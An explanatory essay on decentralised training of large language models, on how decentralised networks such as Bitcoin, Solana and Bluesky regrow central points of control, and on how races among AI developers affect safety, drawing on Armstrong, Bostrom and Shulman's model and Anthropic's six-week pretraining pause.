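Working in step also means one broken machine can stop all the others. Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). A company can replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved copy. But volunteers may leave every few minutes, so a shared project that restarted each time would make little progress.

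### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method that works in rounds like BlockTrain's, except that each site trains a copy of the whole model. The sites communicate less because each takes many steps on its own share of the data before they combine their changes.

Suppose one of the weights starts at 10, and after a round of local training it is 8 at one site and 9 at another. The average change is −1.5, so in the simplest version both sites start the next round with 8.5.

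DiLoCo's developers found that sites could train locally for up to 500 steps between synchronisations with only a small loss of quality. In Epoch AI's example, that would cut communication time from 5,300 years to about 11.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because each copy drifts in a slightly different direction. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and 10,000 sites is far beyond the eight it starts from.

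Sites can also work asynchronously, each sending its update when it is ready instead of waiting for the others. However, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* that by the time a slow site's update arrives, the shared model may have changed so much that the update no longer fits it well.

### Sending less each time

Sites can also compress what they send. SparseLoCo, the method that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used to train a model with 72 billion weights, combines local training with very heavy compression. In each round, worker *r* calculates

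Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

*s*ᵣ = Q(Top-*k*(β*e*ᵣ + Δᵣ))

new *e*ᵣ = β*e*ᵣ + Δᵣ − *s*ᵣ

and all *R* workers then update the shared model:

new θ = θ − α(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_R)/*R*.

θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and θᵣ for the worker's weights after local training, so Δᵣ measures how far they have moved. The worker takes *e*ᵣ, the changes left over from earlier rounds, shrinks them slightly by the factor β, and adds them to Δᵣ. Top-*k* keeps only the *k* largest numbers, and Q rounds them coarsely. The worker sends the result, *s*ᵣ. Whatever it doesn't send becomes the new *e*ᵣ, a technique known as error feedback. The workers then average the messages and move the shared weights by that average times α, the step size.

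Suppose a worker may send only one number per round, β is 0.95, and there is no rounding. Its three weights have moved by 5, 3 and 1, so it sends the 5 and keeps the 3 and 1 for later. In the next round the weights move by 2, 2 and 1. Adding the leftovers, multiplied by β, gives 2, 4.85 and 1.95, so the worker sends the 4.85, which includes most of the 3 it held back. When β is below 1, an unsent change shrinks every round, so Lidin and colleagues' claim that this method avoids losing information is only roughly true. After 20 rounds at 0.95, only 36% of an unsent change is left.

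Covenant-72B's workers took 30 local steps per round. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold compression. Together with the 30 local steps, this would reduce Epoch AI's 5,300 years to about 15 months.

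### Strangers train a 72-billion-weight model

Covenant AI, the company behind the project, reported the finished model in March 2026. At least 70 participants, called peers, contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 in each round and a limit of 20. Peers trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run that trained a much smaller model.

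The reported 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. With the paper's settings, one peer's contribution is about 16 gigabits. At those speeds, uploading it would take 143 seconds and downloading 17 contributions would take about nine minutes. Connections eight times as fast would roughly fit the reported time, so the peers may have had much faster connections than an ordinary household.

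Covenant-72B learned from 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models of similar size that other developers had trained in data centres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven tests:

| Test | Covenant-72B (1.1 trillion tokens) | K2, 65B (1.4 trillion) | LLaMA-2-70B (2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
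| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 on average and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. The comparison shows that strangers can train a usable large model over the internet, but they may still lose some quality by doing so. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and the three models used different training data, so newer, better-filtered text could have made up for some loss from compression. Lidin and colleagues also mention more direct evidence from small experiments, in which SparseLoCo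 did better on some tests than ordinary training on the same data.

### What remained central in Covenant-72B

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training without being on an approved list, but a validator chose which contributions to use. It measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a peer's changes. It also checked whether the changes helped more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text. If they didn't, the peer received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted changes in each round, about seven more than the validator accepted. The system also rescaled unusually large contributions so that no peer could dominate the average.

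This partly answers the question Long had left open of how to check that strangers have done the computing they claim. Testing a sample takes far less computing than repeating all the work. Under the protocol, peers no longer had to trust many strangers, but they did have to trust the one validator that did the testing.

The peers exchanged their contributions through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, so they did not have to connect to one another directly, but a failure of that service could have interrupted all of them at once. Each peer was also expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres, so a volunteer's gaming computer would not have been enough. The project coordinated its peers and rewards through the Bittensor blockchain. Covenant AI has since been in dispute with Bittensor.

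Some designs keep a central server for practical reasons. Luo and colleagues want universities to train models together, but university firewalls often block incoming connections. Every site in their system therefore connects outwards to a cloud server that holds the authoritative copy of the model, which makes the system a star network in Baran's terms. Luo and colleagues tested it on two small models across several universities, and training remained stable.

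### Splitting the layers between machines

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. But a model is a stack of layers, and in pipeline parallelism each machine holds only a few of them. The first machine processes the text and passes its results to the machine with the next layers, and so on to the last machine. Error signals then travel back in reverse order, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers.

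Agora, a system from the company Pluralis, trains one model across many sites over the internet. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis and outside contributors used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens. They divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. Programs called trainers, which hold no weights, sent each piece of text through one machine per stage and avoided machines that had failed.

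Without compression, each stage would have to send the next one 4,096 × 5,120 numbers of 32 bits, or 671 megabits, for every passage of 4,096 tokens. On a connection of 200 megabits per second, that would take more than three seconds. Pluralis therefore restricted what the layers could add to these numbers, so that a machine could send about 51 numbers per token and the next machine could reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. This reduced the traffic a hundredfold.

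Machines holding the same stage also had to keep their copies of its weights similar. Every 20 steps they averaged 5% of the weights in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

Larger models should need less bandwidth for each unit of computation in pipeline training. Doubling the 5,120 numbers per token would double the traffic between stages but quadruple the computation within them, halving the bandwidth needed per unit of computation. But a larger model may also need more stages, and each adds another delay as text passes through the model.

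Outside contributors brought 330 machines in all, but at most about 60 were connected at a time. Most used consumer graphics cards. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those who came back. Per unit of available computing power, the system processed text at 63% of the rate of a comparable data-centre run.

Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B's training error with that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run lasted 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for Pluralis-8B, and its error was slightly lower over those steps. Both runs used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, so the small difference reflects the effect of using unreliable, scattered machines. The comparison doesn't measure how much the compression itself may have reduced quality.

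Pluralis still ran much of the system. Its own machines held the first and last stages, did all the averaging and supplied four copies of every stage in between. The first and last stages alone had 30% of the pooled computing power. If Pluralis's other machines were equally fast, its total share was about 56%. A company server also checked every newcomer's hardware and software and issued the credentials needed to take part. Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless", although newcomers needed this approval. They acknowledge that it "was not decentralized" and say their long-term aim is a protocol with no central orchestration.

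### A model that its contributors cannot copy

No contributor to Pluralis-8B held all the weights, and Pluralis regards this as an advantage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that few people will help pay for an expensive model if anyone can copy it and use it for free. If the model exists only inside the network, the network can charge for access and share the revenue among those who trained it.

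A contributor could try to collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining until it had held every stage. To prevent this, the protocol regularly changes the weights of neighbouring stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, which gives 30 overall. The protocol doubles the first number and halves the second, making them 12 and 2.5. Later it multiplies the first by 5 and divides the second by 5, making them 60 and 0.5. The product is 30 each time, but someone who copied the 12 early on and the 0.5 later would get 6. The real method uses large random matrices, which are much harder to guess than single numbers.

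Long and colleagues tested the method on models with about half a billion and one billion weights. Ten thousand such changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% as much text as training a new one.

Contributors to such a network would own a share of a model they couldn't take with them. They might have a say in how it was run, but little of the freedom to leave that libertarians value. Covenant AI, by contrast, published its weights under a free licence. Pluralis itself could probably assemble Pluralis-8B, since it ran machines in every stage and saved the backup copies.

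### Spreading out the practice attempts

After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. This stage is easier to spread across sites than the earlier training, because most of the computation goes into generating attempts. A machine generating attempts needs a recent copy of the model but doesn't have to exchange gradients with other machines. Its copy can be two to five updates out of date, so it can keep working while new weights are being sent.

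Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion weights. Its system compared several attempts at each problem. If they all scored the same, none was better than the group's average and the model could learn nothing from them, so the system discarded them. It therefore had to generate many more attempts than it used. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights, so about 80% of the work was easy to distribute. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect nevertheless trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

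### Many sites with one owner

Large companies use similar methods, partly because it is difficult to find 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place. A company may be able to build ten linked sites with one gigawatt each instead. OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster of machines, according to the technical notes *multicluster training*.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that Google developed for training across many sites. It divides the chips into "islands" that exchange updates without waiting for one another. If one island fails, the rest continue, and it can rejoin later. In a simulation with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. In another simulation, with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

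Google also trained a real model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over such links. In tests with Gemma 4 models, the new method, which is more resilient, had an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for the usual method.

Google owned all the sites, so in Buterin's terms its run was architecturally decentralised but politically centralised. The two-site run by the company Core Automation in November 2026 also spread the machines but not the control. Methods that let strangers cooperate can therefore also help a large company expand, and a large company can afford much faster links.

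### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

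Epoch AI doubted that decentralised projects could find enough machines to keep this up. It looked at Folding@home and Bitcoin, two of the largest networks that volunteers or paid participants have ever built. Folding@home's volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, and Epoch AI valued Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion.

| Run or comparison | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
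| Largest decentralised runs by December 2025 | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | about 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| An AI data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | about 3 × 10²⁷ |

The figure for Covenant-72B comes from a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and by six. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, enough for three to six more years at the current pace, but thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Even if they did, their compression methods would make their models somewhat weaker for the same amount of computation.

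The two runs of 2026 give no reason to be more optimistic. Twentyfold growth from the top of Epoch AI's range would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, but Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Bandwidth is probably not the main constraint, since the methods described here could be combined and developed further. The harder problem is persuading enough owners of powerful chips to contribute them rather than use them or rent them out.

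Decentralised projects could still train larger open-weight models than volunteers can today, though these models would be some way behind the frontier. As these projects grow, rules that rely on monitoring large data centres will cover a smaller share of the models that people can train.

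## Why decentralised systems grow new centres

At least 70 participants trained Covenant-72B, but one validator decided whose work counted. Galloway and Schneider described similar centres in the internet's name system, email and blockchains, but because they selected their examples, these can't show how often such centres form or how strong they become. Four mechanisms could produce them: increasing returns to size, people's tendency to choose what is already popular, demand for convenience, and the need for someone who can change the rules. There is enough public data on cryptocurrencies and social networks to test all four.

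### Increasing returns

In *Balance of power*, an essay from December 2025, Vitalik Buterin imagines two competitors, one with twice the resources of the other. With economies of scale, the larger makes more than twice as much progress, so a year later it is more than twice as big, and its lead keeps growing. An equation for this is

dx/dt = a·xᵖ,

where x is a competitor's size, t is time and a sets the overall speed. If p is 1, both competitors grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio between them stays at two. If p is above 1, the larger one grows faster.

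Suppose the competitors start at sizes 1 and 2, with a = 0.1 and p = 1.5. At first the smaller grows by 10% a year and the larger by 14%. After ten years their sizes are 4 and 23, so a twofold lead has become almost sixfold. If p were 0.5, the lead would have shrunk to 1.6 times. The equation can't hold for long when p is above 1, because sizes eventually become infinite. In this example, the larger competitor's does so after about 14 years. Buterin thinks two things have usually held leaders back: large organisations become clumsy, and their knowledge leaks to rivals.

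Bitcoin's miners compete to add the next block of transactions to its ledger, and about every ten minutes one of them succeeds and collects a reward. Rewards should be proportional to computing power, which would make p equal to 1. Sakurai and Shudo (2025), in *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks*, calculated that larger miners earn slightly more than that. News of a new block takes a few seconds to spread, and if someone finds a competing block in the meantime, the network discards one of the two. Miners hear of their own blocks immediately, so a large miner wastes less work. A miner with a share α of all computing power earns more than its proportional reward by the fraction

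2*f*(α − Σα²),

where *f* is the chance that another block appears before the news arrives, and Σα² is the sum of every miner's squared share. That sum is the Herfindahl index on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also the size at which a miner breaks even, so the more concentrated mining becomes, the larger a miner must be to get its proportional reward.

If news takes six seconds to spread, *f* is about 1%. With the market shares of October 2026, the largest group of miners would earn 0.2% more than its proportional reward and a tiny miner 0.3% less. Differences in electricity prices, which the model leaves out, could easily outweigh this advantage.

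Fixed costs give large operators a bigger advantage on Solana, a blockchain that uses staking instead of mining. Computers called validators vote to approve transactions, and their votes are weighted by the coins people have locked up, or staked, with them. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) covers Solana over the 15 months to March 2026. Running a validator came to cost about 2.8 SOL (Solana's currency) every two days, almost regardless of how much stake it held. A validator that earns 5 SOL in two days keeps 44% of its revenue after this cost, while one that earns 50 SOL keeps 94%.

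The number of active Solana validators fell from 1,397 to 775, and 78% of those that left were losing money. Some would probably have left anyway, because the price of SOL fell by about 60%. Because mostly small validators left, the largest 20 or so still held a third of the stake, which is enough to block the network.

### Popularity

Under preferential attachment, newcomers choose an option with a probability proportional to how many people already use it. Suppose two identical social media servers start with one user each. After many newcomers have joined, the first server's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 50% chance that one server has at least three-quarters of the users. Which server leads is a matter of chance, but its lead lasts because a few more arrivals barely change a large server's share. On average, the leader's share doesn't grow as it would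 under increasing returns, unless something such as a default setting attracts newcomers to it more strongly than its size alone would.

Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers whose users can follow one another, has such a default in its largest server, mastodon.social. People who arrive from commercial social media tend to sign up there instinctively, according to *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025). *Federating Governance* (2026) looked at 6,660 other servers and found a few very large ones and many small ones. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) studied 20,456 Mastodon users who interacted with people on Meta's network Threads, and found that 63% were on mastodon.social and the rest were on more than 1,400 other servers. The 63% share may not apply to Mastodon users who had no contact with Threads.

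Even the independent servers share hosting companies. In *Where is all of the fediverse?*, Willison describes how Ben Cox traced servers on Mastodon and compatible networks to the companies hosting them. Cox concluded that two companies, Hetzner and OVH, hosted a sizeable part of these networks.

### Convenience

A Bitcoin miner with a millionth of the network's computing power would find a block about once every 19 years. Most miners therefore join a pool, which shares out the rewards and, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026), gives them a predictable cash flow. In return, most let the pool choose which transactions go into a block. By 28 November 2026, independent miners had found only 41 blocks that year, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026). At one block every ten minutes,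 the whole network would have produced about 47,800 in that time.

Email users also moved to a few large providers, as Schneider noted. Nottingham explains in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023) that measures against spam have made it much harder to run an independent mail server. A large provider can also reject a small server's mail, and the server's operator has little recourse. Although the RFC series also publishes the internet's technical standards, this document gives Nottingham's own views.

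Bluesky, another social network, separates tasks that most platforms combine. A personal data server stores a user's posts, a relay collects posts from all the servers, and an app displays them. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that a data server for a few users needs little storage, while a relay needs substantial computing resources. Blacksky, a community project, nevertheless runs its own relay, data server, moderation and app, according to the blog Plurality.

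In January 2026, more than 99% of users on Bluesky's network still depended on the infrastructure of the company behind it, though there were about 2,000 independent data servers. The company was also the only one running a service that assembles the whole network's posts for display. Users most likely stay for convenience, because most would notice little benefit from moving.

### What the measurements add up to

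| System | Who is counted | Combined share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Two largest mining pools | 48% of computing power | October 2026 |
| Bitcoin | Six largest mining pools | 85% of computing power | October 2026 |
| Ethereum | Lido, a staking service | 21% of stake | June 2026 |
| Ethereum | Three cryptocurrency exchanges | About 30% of stake | June 2026 |
| Solana | About 20 validators | 33% of stake | To March 2026 |
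| Solana | 10 to 17 delegators | 33% of stake | To March 2026 |
| Bluesky | One company | Over 99% of users | January 2026 |

The Bitcoin figures come from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, which gives Foundry 26.6%, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%. The Nakamoto coefficient is therefore 3, but it may be 2 in practice. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) reports that several smaller pools send out almost the same draft blocks as AntPool, and so probably relay its work under their own names. If the pools b10c lists were still doing this in October 2026, AntPool's group had 32%, and it and Foundry together had 58%.

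Concentration in mining has risen and fallen, whereas the equation with p above 1 predicts a steady rise. By b10c's count, which ignores the hidden relaying, the two largest pools had less than 30% of the computing power in May 2017 and more than 55% in December 2023, so the 48% of October 2026 is a partial reversal. Brooks (2026) reported in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* that the exchange Binance would close its pool in November, sending its miners to larger operators. The effect should be small, since the pool had only 0.6% of the computing power.

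Ethereum gives stronger evidence that a leader's share can fall. Running a validator requires at least 32 ether, worth over $100,000 when *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) appeared, and pooled staking has consistently made up about half of all staked ether. Lido, the largest pooled service, held 32.5% of all stake in May 2022 but only 20.7% in June 2026, according to the research firm Four Pillars. The ether staked through Lido more than doubled in that time, but the total more than tripled, largely because institutions preferred to stake directly or through specialist firms.

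Will Shannon, who works for Lido, calls the fall in its share healthy in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026). Shannon thinks the greater danger is the exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Binance, which together hold about 30% of the stake and run most of it in-house. Shannon has an interest in saying so, and just 34 of Lido's 700 operators run about 88% of its stake. But the comparison is fair, because the exchanges' combined share is close to the third needed to stop Ethereum from confirming transactions as final.

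On Solana, voting power depends on the number of tokens staked, and most coin owners delegate their stake to a validator, who votes with it. The number of delegators grew from 450,000 to about 600,000, but 10 to 17 of them still directed a third of the stake. Some of these are exchanges or funds acting for many owners, so the count reflects control of the stake rather than ownership. Many token-governed organisations also give members votes in proportion to their holdings, including Lido, whose token holders vote on its policies. A growing membership is therefore poor evidence that power in these organisations is spreading. However, Solana is only an indirect guide to them because its validators vote on transactions rather than policy.

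### Who changes the rules

Even if thousands of people run a system, somebody has to maintain its software and decide on changes. Nottingham gives the example of Ethereum's switch from mining to staking, which cut its energy use but depended on coordinated governance. Most people saw this coordination as benign, but Nottingham still counts it as centralised.

A dispute in April 2026 concerned this power. Covenant AI coordinated Covenant-72B through Bittensor, a blockchain that issues its token, TAO, to projects called subnets. Covenant AI ran three subnets, and these payments, known as emissions, were an important source of its income. Three people, known as the "triumvirate", jointly approve changes to the network.

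On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving and called this arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled the triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending Covenant AI's emissions, removing its power to moderate its own channels, withdrawing its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell 15% within two hours.

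Steeves replied the next day, in a post reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because, he said, they were not running, and the sales had affected emissions as anyone's would. They came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, but had not removed Dare's role as moderator. He said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

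Steeves did not answer the charge that he controlled the triumvirate. On the day Covenant AI left, an anonymous site called Tao Papers claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure he controlled, and that the other two signers had approved them within minutes. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the claim without confirming it.

Even by Steeves's own account, a large token holder can reduce a project's income by selling, and he was able to override Dare in Dare's own channel. On the night of the announcement, he also declared that Bittensor would introduce a new system of subnet ownership. His declaration doesn't prove he could impose that system, but founders often keep such influence even when the formal rules give them no special rights. Covenant AI could leave because its model's weights were already public, while TAO holders bore part of the cost.

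### Do open-weight models follow the same pattern?

Training has strong returns to scale. A model that costs $100 million to train costs $100 per user if a million people use it and $10 if ten million do. Few organisations can pay such a sum before they know whether anyone will want the result. Popularity also attracts programmers, who write tools and adaptations for the models that many others use. Chinese open models are popular among American start-ups, which fits this pattern, although several Chinese companies make them. Convenience and control of the rules matter too, since users without suitable chips rent access from a cloud company and usually depend on the original developer for the next version.

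Preferential attachment should still be weaker among open models than in social networks. People join Mastodon's largest server or stay on Bluesky partly because others are there, but a model works just as well if nobody else uses it. A company can replace one open model with another without persuading its customers to move. The likely result is a small group of developers whose membership changes, with control over the finished copies spread widely. Tracking for several years which base models people adapt would test this. If one developer's share kept rising while rivals released equally good models, attachment would be stronger than this reasoning suggests.

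### Forcing knowledge to spread

Buterin's remedy is to make knowledge spread faster than leaders can pull ahead. In the earlier example, suppose the smaller competitor also closes a tenth of the gap each year by copying the larger one. After ten years their sizes are about 14 and 23, so the larger is about 1.7 times the size of the smaller, down from twice the size at the start. Without the copying, it would have been almost 6 times the size.

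Governments can mandate such diffusion. Buterin's examples include the European Union's rule that devices must use USB-C charging sockets, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also supports *adversarial interoperability*, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making a product that works with an existing one without permission from the existing product's maker. One example is an alternative app for a social network, and an AI example might be a tool that moves a user's chat history to a rival's chatbot.

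The example assumes that the leader invests just as much when others can copy the results, which may not be true. A mandate also needs an authority strong enough to enforce it. Adversarial interoperability does not need such an authority, but companies can block it, and Nottingham notes that large websites obtained legal prohibitions against interoperability. Adversarial interoperability also does not give a new developer the chips to train a competing model.

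In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?*, Nottingham is cautious about technical remedies in general. Standards are voluntary, so several of the largest services built on the chat protocol XMPP chose not to connect with others. Some functions, such as making sure that no two websites have the same name, need a centre. A body with many kinds of members can supervise such a centre, but the interests it governs may capture that body. When engineers remove centralisation in one place, Nottingham writes, it "has a habit of popping up elsewhere". He concludes that decentralised standards may be necessary but are not sufficient, and recommends designing them so that people can easily switch providers.

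Solana's support for small validators shows how a remedy for centralisation can create a new centre. The Solana Foundation pays some of these validators' costs and adds to their stake for a year. Of the validators that left, 71% had once received this support and became unprofitable after losing it. Sokoto and colleagues found that such programmes direct about 17% of all stake, which gives the organisations that run them considerable power over which validators survive.

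### Is a replaceable centre good enough?

Defenders of these systems can reply that a centre matters less if people can replace it. Chinese companies dominated Bitcoin mining pools for over a decade, but Foundry, an American company, became the largest about a year after it started, helped by China's crackdown in 2021. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) similarly argues that if the company behind Bluesky turned against its users, they could move their data to other servers and carry on in a copy of the app.

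This is a good argument where leaving is quick and people have done it. A miner can switch pools by changing a setting, but someone who withdrew ether in mid-2026 to stake it elsewhere would have faced a queue of more than 50 days. Bluesky's users have not yet tried to leave in large numbers, and if they did, independent servers would need room for millions of them. Their identities also depend on a single directory, where *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found 66.9 million entries. The company announced in 2025 that it would transfer the directory to an independent Swiss association, which would remove one obstacle to leaving.

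A centre can do harm quickly, before anyone replaces it. According to b10c, a pool with 40% of Bitcoin's computing power has about a 50% chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks, which takes roughly an hour. Users who noticed the next day could still leave, but too late to prevent the harm.

In AI, a centre that hosts open-weight models is easier to replace than one that develops them. A business that rents access to an open-weight model can run the same model with another host if the first raises its prices. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the business can keep using the old one, but the business will fall behind unless somebody else pays to train a successor.

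## Dangers that grow with the number of AI developers

Customers are safer when several companies could each train a successor to the model they use. But each additional developer also exposes everyone else to one more organisation that may cut corners to beat its competitors, misjudge a model's dangers, or supply a model to someone who wants to cause harm. These dangers come from political decentralisation in training and in the release of weights.

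### A race to finish first

Developers who fear losing a race may trade caution for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the outcome depends on how careful the winner was. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.
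- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI will work properly instead of causing a disaster.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is high, skill matters more than recklessness.

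Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to the team, so it gains ε*es*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

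*s* = μ/(*en*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams are completely safe. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The second team could overtake it only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose. In both cases, *s* is capped at 1.

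With *e* = 0.5, the chance of a disaster is:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding AI teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

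In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning their rivals' capabilities lowers the danger when μ is 1 but raises it when μ is 5, because a strong team that would otherwise have felt secure may discover a rival close behind. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. In the first row, doubling that number does not raise the danger if enmity halves. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects.

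The model isolates a mechanism but can't measure how strong it is in practice. Its race has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and may lose customers when one misbehaves. Some safety work therefore helps a company to win, but the model rules this out by always subtracting safety from a company's score.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

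Competition can also spread good practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, and he accepts that a race to the bottom is also "very real". This mechanism works best for precautions that recruits and customers can see.

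### What one company's delay achieves

Anthropic recently chose on its own to postpone its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

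The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Eli Lifland gives the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and thinks it is slightly too low.

The effect is so small partly because of competition and partly because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Even a company with no rivals would therefore have lost less than six weeks of progress. The estimate also measures only time, so it doesn't count the lower risk of theft if the company uses the six weeks to secure its model weights.

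Waiting before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the automation of AI research, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for it.

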